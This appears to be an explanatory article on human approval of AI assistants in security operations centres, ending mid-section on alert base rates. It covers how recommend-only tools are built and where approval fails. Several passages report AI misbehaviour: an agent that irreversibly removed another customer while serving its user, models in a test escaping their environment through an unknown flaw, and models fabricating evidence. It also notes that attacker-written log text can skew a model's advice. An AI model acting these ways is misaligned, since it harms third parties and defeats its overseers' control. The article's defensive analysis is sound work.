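# Human validation in AI-assisted security operations: what it guarantees and where it fails

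## Security operations centres, AI assistants and the human-validation requirement

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, accounts and networks, investigates signs of attack and responds to real attacks. Some organisations run their own SOC, and others pay a specialist company to watch their systems around the clock. The team works daily with alerts, which are notices from a detection system that some activity matches a pattern of attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Sorting them is slow and repetitive, and SOCs have begun to hand parts of the work to AI tools, mainly ones built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

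Many of these tools are only allowed to gather evidence and propose a verdict (malicious, benign or uncertain) or an action, which a human analyst must approve before it takes effect. This requirement, called human validation, is meant to prevent a tool's mistake from leading to a missed intrusion or a needless shutdown. Whether it does depends on what the analyst does before approving, and on the time, knowledge and evidence the analyst has.

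### One alert, from detection to closed ticket

Suppose someone signs in to an accountant's email account at three in the morning, with the right password, from a country where the company has no staff. The sign-in leaves a log entry, which goes to the SOC's central log platform, called a security information and event management (SIEM) system. A SIEM runs queries over the collected logs, some on a cycle and some when an analyst needs them, and returns dashboards, reports or alerts (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). A query for sign-ins from unusual places matches this one, so the SOC now has an alert and a ticket, the file in which analysts record what they find and decide.

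The next step is triage, the first decision about whether to close the alert as benign or investigate it further. The most junior staff usually do this. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes the roles at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems. First-tier analysts sort incoming alerts, look up the reputation of internet addresses and escalate complex cases. Second-tier analysts coordinate the response to intermediate incidents and examine the logs in more depth, while senior and threat analysts lead the hard investigations and oversee major incidents.

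The analyst can go wrong in two ways. If the accountant is on holiday and reading email in a hotel, a malicious verdict is a false positive, and acting on it locks out a legitimate user. If a thief has the password, a benign verdict is a false negative, or miss, and the thief keeps access. A locked-out accountant will phone the help desk within the hour, but nobody reports a miss, so the SOC may learn of it weeks later or never. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes telling false positives from true ones as a key challenge of the job, because the evidence is scattered over several platforms and time is short. For the study, two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC.

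To investigate the login, the analyst checks where else the foreign address has appeared, whether the accountant confirmed the sign-in on a phone, and what happened in the mailbox afterwards. If the accountant's laptop may be involved, the analyst also uses endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that records which programs run and can disconnect the machine from the network. Much of this work is retrieving data and moving it between systems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on about fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral students worked shifts as first-tier analysts. Each system had its own interface, login and query conventions. The students spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time making judgements.

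An AI assistant is most useful here. The Companion, built by Banstola and colleagues, starts from a ticket number or a pasted alert. For an alert about contact with a suspicious outside address, it checks the address against threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that communicated with it, traces that machine's temporary network address to a particular device, and looks up the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. The Companion then drafts a report in the analysts' own format. It can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them, and the analyst chooses whether to rely on the draft, continue by hand or ignore it.

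If the evidence points to a thief, the SOC moves to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by disabling the account or isolating the laptop. SOCs often run such actions through a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which holds playbooks, or fixed sequences of steps for particular events. In a companion document, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) gives isolating the source of an event as an example of a playbook action, and says that automated actions can complement human incident responders but do not replace them. An AI assistant can propose which playbook to run and against which account. Under a human-validation rule, an analyst must approve the proposal before the playbook starts.

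Last, the analyst writes up the verdict and closes the ticket. An assistant can draft the text, but the closure needs approval too, because closing the accountant's alert as benign ends the organisation's attention to the event, even though it changes nothing in any system. Some teams require a person's approval for actions but let the tool dismiss alerts by itself. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online forum posts, reports one practitioner whose team used LLMs to assess high-volume, low-impact alerts and sent only the outliers to people. In that arrangement, people can catch the tool's false positives but not its false negatives, because nobody reviews the alerts it dismisses.

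### Who approves, who supervises and who is absent

A person who must approve each action can block it by doing nothing, because the system waits for a decision. A supervisor has less control, because the system acts unless the supervisor notices a problem and intervenes in time. If no person is involved, the system acts and may leave a log entry that somebody might read later.

Engineers have a finer scale. In 2000, human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each stage to a different degree. They ranked these degrees using a ten-level list based on 1978 work by Sheridan and William Verplank. The levels apply to the accountant's login as follows.

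| Level | What the computer does | The suspicious login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst decides and disables the account unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The tool lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shortlists disabling the account or forcing a new password |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends disabling the account |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It disables the account after the analyst's click |
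| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It disables the account in ten minutes unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It disables the account and notifies the analyst |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The analyst learns of it by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only the cases it rates as serious |
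| 10 | Decides and acts alone | It disables the account and ignores the analyst |

Up to level 5, the system does not act without a person's decision. At levels 6 and 7 the person supervises, though at level 7 they can only undo what the system has already done. From level 8 upwards, the person has no dependable part in the decision.

A recommend-only tool has no single place on this scale because its level of automation varies across the four stages. The Companion automates almost all of the information gathering and much of the analysis. Such a tool usually sits at level 4 for choosing an action, since it recommends one verdict or response, and at level 1 for carrying it out, since it has no power to act. Many organisations, however, connect the analyst's approval to a playbook, so that one click both accepts a recommendation to disable an account and disables it. The tool and playbook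 together then work at level 5, even though the tool alone remains recommend-only. The analyst no longer carries out the decision as a separate step, and so loses a chance to reconsider it.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that scales of this sort, which run in a single line from human control to full automation, wrongly imply that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman adds that the four stages refine the line but keep that implication. Shneiderman instead treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and recommends that designers aim high on both. The Companion is a fairly good example, because it takes over hours of lookups and leaves the verdict to the analyst. But high automation in the early stages also affects the later ones, because an analyst who did not gather the evidence sees only what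 the tool gathered.

Names for these arrangements are inconsistent. Nath and colleagues use "human in the loop" for workflows in which a person approves or rejects the tool's proposal before anything happens. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) defines five SOC levels, modelled on the standard for self-driving cars. It places tools that await explicit approval for critical actions at level 2, but uses "human-in-the-loop" for level 3, where AI agents carry out defined tasks themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional situations. A vendor could honestly use the phrase for either arrangement, so a buyer needs to ask which actions wait for a person and what the system does if that person never answers.

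### Nominal and actual validation

Even at level 4 or 5, the scale describes only who has the authority to decide, not whether that person looks at anything.

Validation is nominal when it requires only a recorded approval, whether or not anyone examined the evidence. In the example of the accountant's login, the assistant might recommend closing the alert as benign because the accountant is travelling. An analyst who is forty tickets behind might read the word "benign" and approve the closure. The ticket would then show the analyst's name and the time of approval, but if the assistant had confused two employees with the same surname, nothing in this procedure would reveal the mistake.

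Actual validation means that the person examined the evidence and both could and would have rejected a wrong recommendation. For example, another analyst receives the same proposal, opens the sign-in log and the travel booking, and sees that the booking belongs to someone else. The mailbox records also show a new rule forwarding all mail to an outside address. The analyst rejects the recommendation and disables the account.

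For validation to be more than nominal, the analyst must be both able and willing to reject a wrong recommendation. Even a careful analyst could not have found the forwarding rule without access to the mailbox records, and access would not have helped an analyst who always accepts the tool's verdict. When the recommendation is right, a careful approval and a careless one leave the same entry in the ticket, so counting approvals measures only nominal validation. Telling careful approvals from careless ones requires evidence of what the analyst would have done with a wrong recommendation, which ordinary ticket records rarely contain.

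### How SOCs use these tools now

Nath and colleagues collected 1,703 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit and analysed the 892 about LLMs in security operations, dated December 2022 to September 2025. They found three degrees of autonomy. Most commonly, practitioners described the LLM as an aid to investigation. The analyst supplies logs, screenshots or a timeline, asks for connections or hypotheses, and draws the conclusion. Less often, the tool made a first assessment of incoming alerts and proposed actions for an analyst to approve or reject. Only five posts described fully autonomous handling of whole classes of routine tasks. In one, a self-described head of security reported a system that rated the severity of incidents and then isolated computers or disabled accounts by itself.

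Triage and incident response appeared in 139 of the 325 posts that named a use, more than any other purpose. But among posts that described uses already adopted, they made up 18%, behind scripts and database queries (28%) and reports and documentation (26%). Part of the reason is probably that scripts and reports are easier to check. An analyst can test a script or reread a paragraph in a minute, but has to go back to the logs to check a verdict on a login.

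Use of AI assistants has been growing. Of the 373 posts that indicated an adoption stage, 200 described active use, 123 were from people evaluating the tools or curious about them, and 50 described no use. The share describing active use rose from 27% in the year to September 2024 to 58% in the following period. The earlier figure is based on only 26 posts, so the increase is more certain than its size. Posters who were still evaluating mentioned security-specific products about twice as often as general chatbots, and some managers among them asked about "AI SOC analysts", which are marketed as able to take over first- and second-tier work.

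Opinions on speed were mostly favourable (54 posts to 10), but individual reports varied widely. One senior analyst said average triage time fell from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Another practitioner, whose SOAR platform had been replaced by an LLM-driven workflow, reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the LLM as working on incidents. Neither figure is supported by measurements.

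The forum posts are also not a representative sample of SOCs. Of the 892 relevant posts, 863 came from one forum. Nath and colleagues could not verify anyone's job or employer, and they note that Reddit users tend to follow new technology more closely than other practitioners do, which would raise the adoption figures. The five posts about autonomous tools show that some practitioners report running them, but cannot be used to estimate how common such tools are across the industry.

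Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts put to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts were in Ireland and Canada, according to *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency that analysed the data. The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned computer commands, and analysts typically pasted in a command and asked what it did. Another 22% asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, and 11% concerned code. Three quarters of the 532 multi-step conversations had only two or three queries. The number of analysts active in a month rose from four at the start to 25 in February 2024.

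About 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and context and want to decide for themselves. The researchers recommend tools that present evidence first and leave out the verdict.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential information. It could explain a command but had no information about the accountant, the travel booking or last week's alerts, so an analyst had little reason to ask it for a verdict. Singh and colleagues also found that GPT-4's replies about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, and many included risks and recommended follow-up steps. An analyst who asked only what a command does could therefore receive most of a verdict.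 The 4% figure is good evidence of how analysts used a general chatbot in 2023, but it cannot show how they treat an assistant that reads the logs and gives an unrequested conclusion on every ticket.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their sample. Participants were volunteers at one company, and one of them submitted about 600 of the queries, although the ranking of the main tasks held when the researchers excluded the heaviest users. The study did not measure speed or accuracy, so it cannot show whether the analysts' decisions improved. Interview studies such as *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), with 25 practitioners, cover multiple employers.

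### Why organisations require a person's approval

The most common reason is that the tools make mistakes. Hahn and colleagues attribute practitioners' caution to hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) and to incorrect or inconsistent answers. In the forum posts, 55 of the 58 opinions on reliability were negative. One poster invented a name for a piece of malware and received a confident description of it, and another complained that LLMs fabricate evidence to support a wrong conclusion. On what the tools can do, however, favourable posts outnumbered unfavourable ones by 174 to 97, and several posters praised the tools for clearing away false positives. The posts describe a tool that is often useful but sometimes wrong in the same tone, so a reviewer cannot tell from the wording which recommendations need a second look.

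Local knowledge is another reason for human validation. Banstola and colleagues found that triage combined formal procedures with knowledge of the organisation's own systems, users and recurring alerts. A person in the SOC may know that the finance team is at a conference abroad this week, which no log would show. This argument holds only if the reviewer knows such things. At the university, most analysts were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for one or two years. Nath and colleagues point to a longer-term problem: overseeing an LLM takes experience, which analysts gain through the entry-level work that LLMs are taking over.

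Containment can also cause damage. Isolating a server stops every service that runs on it, and disabling the wrong account on the last day of the quarter may delay closing a company's books. CyberMaterial's *New CISA SIEM and SOAR cyber guide released*, a summary of the government guidance on these platforms, lists automating appropriate responses without disrupting normal operations among the main challenges. This is a strong reason to have a person approve disruptive actions, but it doesn't support having a person approve benign verdicts, where the danger is that a real threat gets no response.

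Finally, someone must answer for the decision. Banstola and colleagues state the working rule that a human analyst has to close the ticket and is responsible for it, whether or not the AI supplied wrong information. Laws and contracts may add other duties. Accountability is the only purpose of the requirement that an organisation can meet on paper, because a name and a time in the ticket identify who is answerable even if that analyst never opened the sign-in log. An analyst must open the log to catch the tool's error, bring in the fact about the conference or spare the company a needless shutdown.

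## How recommend-only tools are built and what the construction guarantees

An organisation can introduce human validation by telling its analysts to review whatever the tool proposes, but that instruction doesn't limit what the tool can do. If the tool signs in to the company's identity system as an administrator, it can disable an employee's account before anyone has looked at the alert. A recommend-only tool therefore also needs a technical barrier, which designers build by splitting a single job into three powers with different holders.

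Advising means reading the evidence and proposing a verdict or action. Authorising means deciding that a specific action may go ahead, and executing means carrying it out with credentials that can change a system. An analyst working by hand can do all three, and so can a fully autonomous agent. In a recommend-only design, the model can only advise. When it proposes disabling the accountant's account, an analyst authorises the action, and a separate service that doesn't accept commands from the model sends the command.

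The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) observes that an agent's capabilities in security work often depend less on its language model than on what its tools let it inspect and execute. The same is true of the damage it can do, so a buyer learns more from a list of the agent's permissions and connections than from a demonstration of its answers.

### From proposal to action

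A recommend-only assistant is limited first by its credentials, the accounts or keys it uses to sign in to other software. With read-only credentials, it can fetch the accountant's sign-in records, but the identity system rejects any request to disable the account. Because the identity system enforces this limit, it holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Banstola and colleagues' Companion works this way.

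Permissions tend to be wider than the job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that organisations often grant too much at the design stage, and gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Microsoft's documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent, which classifies alerts in the company's Defender product, shows how this can happen. The customer can create a new identity for the agent or connect an existing user account, in which case the agent inherits all of that account's permissions. Microsoft recommends a new identity with minimal permissions, but an administrator could still connect an account with far more.

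If a model proposes actions as free-form commands, a single bad one could do almost anything on the computer that runs it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model must choose from a fixed list of six actions: block an internet address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a prepared template. The model supplies the action's name and its arguments, such as the address or user. A central manager checks that the action is on the list and that each argument has the right form. It then inserts the arguments into a prewritten command, scans the result for forbidden programs and characters, and passes it to a small program on the affected computer.

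These checks catch malformed requests, but a well-formed request can still be the wrong one. In a live run, Koutidis and colleagues fed the system 54 simulated alerts from three kinds of attack, and the model proposed 41 actions. For a password-guessing attack it made 36 proposals, all to block the correct address. In another scenario it proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert, and the argument check would have rejected that command. In the third, the misuse of a valid account as in the accountant's case, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the user. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a contained failure because blocking an address is on the permitted list, but a thief who has the password can sign in again from another address. The system held all 41 proposals for manual approval and carried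 out none, so only an analyst who knew the difference between blocking an address and disabling an account could have corrected the choice.

A policy check then tests the proposal against the organisation's rules, such as a requirement that staff collect evidence from a computer before restoring it. A simple approach is to write the rules into the model's instructions. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted response plans from a catalogue of five actions, two of which, isolating a computer and restoring one, required approval. Adding the policy text lowered the share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke a rule from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 36% to 87%. A fixed program that checked the finished plans removed 466 offending actions, 431 of them proposals to restore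 a computer, without removing any step the analysts had taken in the same incident.

The percentages overstate how badly the models did. A plan counted as breaking a rule if it included an approval-gated action with no approval on file, but a recommend-only tool is partly meant to propose such actions for approval. In daily use, holding these actions for an analyst would make more sense than deleting them, and the checking program has a setting for that. Newer models may also follow written rules better. Still, the same text changed two models' results in opposite directions, which is a good reason to do the check in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time.

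An approval has to apply to one specific action. If an analyst approves "contain the compromised account" and the assistant fills in the account name afterwards, the approval would also cover the wrong employee's account. The approval record should therefore specify the action, target and duration before the analyst decides, and should be valid for only one use. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that stores the exact command, generates the approval request from it and executes only the stored version.

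Only the execution service holds credentials that can change systems, and it should reject any request without a matching approval. It also applies safeguards in case the analyst approves a mistake. A protected-asset list names machines, accounts and addresses that the service must not touch, such as a payroll server or a gateway that hundreds of people share. A time limit lifts a block after a set period, such as an hour, unless someone renews it. Rollback restores the earlier state, which is easy for a disabled account but may be impossible for a deleted file. Where rollback cannot work, the approval is the last chance to prevent the harm. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request, and had no way to reverse the removal.

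Finally, an audit log records the proposal, the evidence, the policy result, the approver's name and the outcome. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent that records every step, from the model's reasoning to the analyst's sign-off, in a ledger designed to prevent later changes. Risk officers who evaluated the agent before deployment repeatedly called the ledger its most important asset. The ledger is useful to them because they have to account for incidents afterwards, but a log cannot stop an action.

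### A broker between the model and the logs

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) applies the separation to log searches, the earliest part of an investigation. Its design uses Kusto Query Language (KQL), which analysts use to search Microsoft's security data. Although ordinary KQL queries only read data, the model never runs them. It sends each proposed query to a broker, a program that decides whether the query may run.

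Suppose an alert reports a suspicious scheduled task, a program set to start automatically at certain times. The analyst opens a session, selects the case and an approved time window, and describes what might have happened. The model turns this into a structured plan that isn't executable yet. The system then looks up the tables and columns in the organisation's data and retrieves an approved query template for scheduled tasks. Detection engineers own and test these templates and keep a history of changes. Another component fills in the permitted details, such as the time window.

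The broker checks the completed query against the analyst's permissions, the allowed data sources, the time range, the maximum number of rows and the rules for sensitive fields. It can approve, modify or reject the query, or escalate it to a person. If it approves the query, a read-only adapter, which connects to one data source, runs it under the adapter's own limited identity. The results return in a common format, and the model explains them, keeping its interpretation separate from the evidence.

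Here the broker authorises searches mostly by rule, and a person has to approve only the sensitive ones. This is reasonable because a query changes nothing and an investigation may need dozens. The design does not cover isolating a device, disabling an account or deleting email, which De La Cruz and colleagues say need separate governance.

The broker's log records each request from the analyst's stated purpose to the final decision on the case, including the template, the generated query, the policy result, any approval, the running time and the number of rows returned. Managers can use it to tell whether an investigation failed because the model planned badly, a control let something through, or the tool did not suit the analysts' work. A blocked query may mean that the analyst asked for too much or that the library lacks a template people need.

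De La Cruz and colleagues report no operational results, but they propose a test plan. It begins offline, with targets of at least 95% of queries matching the real data structure, a time filter on every query that needs one, and every planted unsafe request blocked. Later stages replay closed incidents, simulate attacks, run a supervised pilot and allow limited production use. The plan compares the broker with handwritten queries, a fixed library and AI without a broker, and it removes one control at a time to see what each contributes. Until someone runs these tests, the case for the design rests on its permissions, which an engineer can inspect. Nobody has measured how often the broker would block a search that an analyst legitimately needed, and De La Cruz and colleagues accept that an over-cautious broker could make the tool worthless.

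### Rules that decide and a model that advises

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes as far as blocking traffic at the firewall. The system is for educational networks, where many people may share one internet address and a mistaken block can cut off all of them.

A recommend-only tool starts with an alert that a detection system has already stored. A rule engine compares the alert with fixed thresholds, sets the severity and selects a playbook before the language model receives anything. The model then writes an explanation and suggests investigation steps. It cannot change the severity, the playbook, the time limit or the firewall. Another program checks the model's text and replaces unsupported statements with values from the rules or from prewritten reference notes.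 If the model returns nothing, the tool sends the notes alone.

An event's severity determines who authorises the response. A low-risk source goes on a watchlist, and repeated activity can raise its rating. A medium-risk event waits for an administrator's approval. For a high-risk event, the system may contain the threat immediately if the current policy permits it, and the model explains the action afterwards. Neither the model nor the administrator has more power in this case than in the others. Whoever set the thresholds and the policy authorised the block in advance, without knowing about this event.

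Only a separate component, the Response Engine, can apply a response. It checks the list of protected addresses again immediately before acting, because someone may have added an address since the first check. It can set time limits, roll back its own rules, and do a dry run that changes nothing. The database records the administrator's decision separately from the technical result, so if the firewall fails to apply an approved block, the record shows both the approval and the failure. If the system crashes during an action, it inspects the firewall on restart. If it cannot confirm that the rule is there, it holds the incident for a person instead of repeating the action.

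All 96 functional tests gave the expected results. In 30 of them, Huynh and colleagues gave the rule engine alerts with normal and boundary values, and it chose the predefined severity and playbook. This is good evidence that the program follows its own table. The tests provide little evidence about whether the thresholds suit a real network, because Huynh and colleagues fixed those values for the experiment rather than deriving them from a school's traffic. Smaller groups of tests covered protected addresses (12 cases), human approval (10) and the creation and removal of firewall rules (12).

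A stress test put 100 events through the queue in 14 seconds, with no duplicates and no unintended firewall rules. All 100 events were on the protected list, so they skipped both the model and the firewall. The test therefore shows that the queue can keep track of 100 events, but not that containment is safe under pressure. In another experiment, eight medium-risk alerts did compete for the model, and again there were no unintended rules.

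The model did poorly when Huynh and colleagues ran ten invented cases three times each. The rules and reference notes alone met every automatic criterion in all 30 runs. The version with the model did so in 18, and the checking program had to intervene in every run. The model was very small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the criteria rewarded agreement with predefined answers, which favours prewritten notes. Even so, the experiment illustrates the purpose of the separation, because the severity and the playbook stayed the same although the model's text was often unusable.

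No administrators used the system in a long-term pilot. The study ran everything on one computer with simulated alerts and did not measure wrongful blocks, interrupted services or analysts' workload.

### The guarantee and the failures that break it

If these parts work and no other path to execution exists, the tool changes nothing without a human act. The model can misread the travel booking, invent evidence or name the wrong employee, and every account still stays as it was until a person approves an action. Unusually for a safety claim about AI, this one does not depend on the model's accuracy, so an organisation can rely on it without testing the model.

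However, the human may approve an action with a careless click. The execution service can check who approved which action but not whether that person examined the evidence, so the barrier alone guarantees only nominal validation.

The guarantee also covers only actions that the policy sends to a person. *SENTINEL-RL* sorts actions into tiers. Its agent gathers information freely and carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once another AI component has checked the reasoning. Only commands in the top tier wait for an analyst's approval. The agent could therefore quarantine the accountant's inbox by mistake before any person has seen the decision.

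Depending on which part fails, either the system can change something that nobody approved, or the approval step stays in place but loses one of its protections.

| Part | Example of a failure | Can something change without a human act? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The assistant runs under an administrator's account | Yes, it can disable accounts directly |
| Function list | An outdated list still includes a function that resets passwords at once | Yes, the assistant can call it |
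| Policy check | The rules class disabling an account as routine | Yes, no approval request appears |
| Approval record | The service accepts last week's approval, or one for another employee | Yes, for the action nobody approved |
| Execution service | It accepts commands from the assistant as well as approved requests | Yes, the assistant can bypass the analyst |
| Argument check | It passes a valid address that belongs to the company's own gateway | No, but the analyst receives a harmful proposal |
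| Protected-asset list | The payroll server is missing from it | No, but one mistaken approval can stop payroll |
| Time limit and rollback | A block never expires | No, but a mistake lasts until someone notices |
| Audit log | It lists the tool's actions under an analyst's name | No, but nobody can later tell who acted |

Several of these resemble faults that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe, and the ones below can occur even if the model makes no mistake. If a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that no longer applies. Incomplete or outdated lists can give an agent access to commands it should not have. Weak separation between components lets an intruder move from one to the next. When an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the log entries look legitimate, which delays discovery.

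The condition about other paths is the hardest to verify, because the path may run through a system unrelated to the AI tool. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that sorts unusual logins into threat categories and uses the category to select a response, which can include control signals to other systems. This fairly conventional design shows how a label can trigger an action. Suppose a SOC lets its assistant write a category on tickets, and years earlier someone configured a playbook to disable the account on any ticket marked "credential theft". The assistant can then disable an account by choosing that category, even though it has no access to the identity system. To find such a path, someone has to trace everything the tool can write and every system that reads it.

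A recommend-only tool may also reach the execution service through a path that nobody configured. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a test, with the usual deployment safeguards switched off, in which OpenAI models went beyond their intended environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Firm isolation between the tool and the execution service is therefore worthwhile even if no diagram shows a connection between them.

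### What read-only access can still do

An assistant with read-only permission cannot change anything, but it may still read sensitive data. Security logs contain employees' names, the addresses of websites they visited and the subjects of their emails, and some tools can read the emails themselves. A query for everything an accountant did last month could show an analyst medical or family matters when the alert concerned only one login, and read-only permission alone would not prevent this. The broker of De La Cruz and colleagues limits this exposure by restricting sensitive fields according to the user's role and requiring approval for sensitive searches.

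Queries also use computing capacity. One that omits the time range may scan years of records, raising the cloud bill and slowing other people's searches. An analyst who writes such a query by hand usually notices the delay and stops, whereas an assistant can issue many in a row. Row limits, time limits and a query budget keep the cost down and are easy to enforce because a program can check them before the query runs.

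Misleading results are harder to control. A query can run without error but search the wrong table or rely on an outdated list of suspicious addresses. If the assistant searches for mailbox rules in a table that does not cover the accountant's mailbox, it gets an empty result and may report that no forwarding rule exists. The broker's templates and its lookup of the current data structure make this less likely, but they cannot ensure that the assistant asked the right question. Logs also contain text written by attackers, which can skew the model's advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists reliance on untrusted inputs among the ways badly designed AI systems create new attack paths.

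### Decisions that change no system

The barrier protects systems from unapproved changes, but it doesn't prevent a wrong decision to close an alert, because closing an alert doesn't change any system. In the mailbox example, a wrong decision leaves the thief with access to the accountant's mailbox.

Microsoft's triage agent starts automatically when a supported alert appears. If it judges the alert malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst, and if it judges the alert a false alarm, it classifies it as a false positive and resolves it without human approval. For alerts about user accounts, the agent needs two kinds of read access and one permission to manage alerts. The supported types include, in preview, suspicious inbox rules like those email thieves create. If the agent mistook a thief's forwarding rule for the mailbox owner's, it could cause the SOC to stop looking into the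 theft, even with no permission to change the mailbox.

Analysts can filter for the incidents the agent has handled, read its reasoning and change the classification. An alert stays closed unless an analyst chooses to look at it, so the analysts act as supervisors. The number of real attacks a SOC misses this way depends on the accuracy of the agent's benign verdicts.

SOCs closed alerts without human review long before they had language models. Defender has a built-in rule that resolves alerts about emails users report as phishing, and customers must switch it off before the agent can examine those alerts. Replacing that rule with an agent that examines each email could well reduce missed attacks. But a reviewer can know what a fixed rule will close by reading it once, while an agent judges each case separately, so the reviewer has to look at individual cases to know what it closed.

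Official advice concentrates on actions whose harm is immediately visible. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the international guidance on AI agents calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", and its examples are system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and deleting critical records. A SOC that required approval only for these actions would let the AI close alerts without approval, although a wrongly closed alert can do more harm than an unnecessary reset.

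Ranking has a similar effect when there are more alerts than people can read. If the assistant ranks the accountant's login 300th and the analysts get through only 200 alerts in their shift, the alert stays open but nobody investigates it. In the framework of Ghantasala and colleagues, the severity of the assigned category determines how urgently the system reports an event, so a wrong category can delay when a person first hears of it. An approval step would not help much, because there is no single action to approve. The analyst would have to review the order of the whole queue.

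A summary can determine the outcome even when the analyst must approve the closure. The assistant may accurately report that the accountant is travelling, that the password was correct and that the address has no bad reputation. If it leaves out the new forwarding rule, the analyst has good reason to approve, and both the approval record and the log will be in order. Read-only credentials cannot prevent the omission, because the tool has permission to read the evidence and decide what to mention.

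## Alert volume, rare attacks and the time available for each check

An analyst has to open the mailbox records to notice that a summary has left out a forwarding rule, and that takes minutes. The time a SOC can spare for each alert depends on how many alerts it gets and how many people it has. A manager can therefore work out whether careful approval is possible before buying a tool.

### The time budget of a shift

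TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey paid for by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations. The average organisation surveyed receives 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to handle them, and investigates 37%. If all seven work an eight-hour shift and do nothing else, they have 47 seconds for each alert received.

A real investigation takes much longer. In the user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a tool that traces attacks through logs, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. The share of alerts a team can examine is its total working minutes divided by the minutes needed to examine every alert. At ten minutes each, the seven people can examine 336 alerts, or 8%. The 37% they report would be about 1,600 alerts at roughly two minutes each, so either software did most of the investigating or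 many of the investigations were brief.

The same seven people fare very differently at other volumes.

| Alerts per day | Time per alert | Share examined at 10 minutes each | Share examined at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 minutes | All | All |
| 1,000 | 3.4 minutes | 34% | 17% |
| 4,330 | 47 seconds | 8% | 4% |
| 24,000 | 8 seconds | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Seven people checking alerts each day is a generous estimate. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by the security training company SANS, the most common answer to how many people a SOC needs was ten full-time staff. If ten people work five-day weeks, about seven are at work on an average day, but they also cover incident response, threat intelligence and engineering. And 79% of the SOCs run around the clock, which spreads the same people over three shifts.

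Most organisations cannot hire enough analysts to close the gap. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the AI vendor TandemTrace, calculates that 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. The multiplication is right, but it assumes that every alert needs its own ten minutes. In practice, SOCs filter alerts, group duplicates and do not investigate low-severity ones.

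### Why most alarms are false even when the detector is good

Much of this volume follows from how rare attacks are. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the argument for a small network that writes a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. That proportion is the base rate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

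P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)]

Suppose the detector catches every attack record and raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records. It flags 20 attack records and about ten harmless ones, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless records, it flags about 1,000 of them, and only 2% of its alarms are real. The false-alarm rate affects this share much more than the detection rate does, because there are so many more harmless records than attack records. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of attack records.

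The example below holds the detector constant to show the effect of the base rate. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events.

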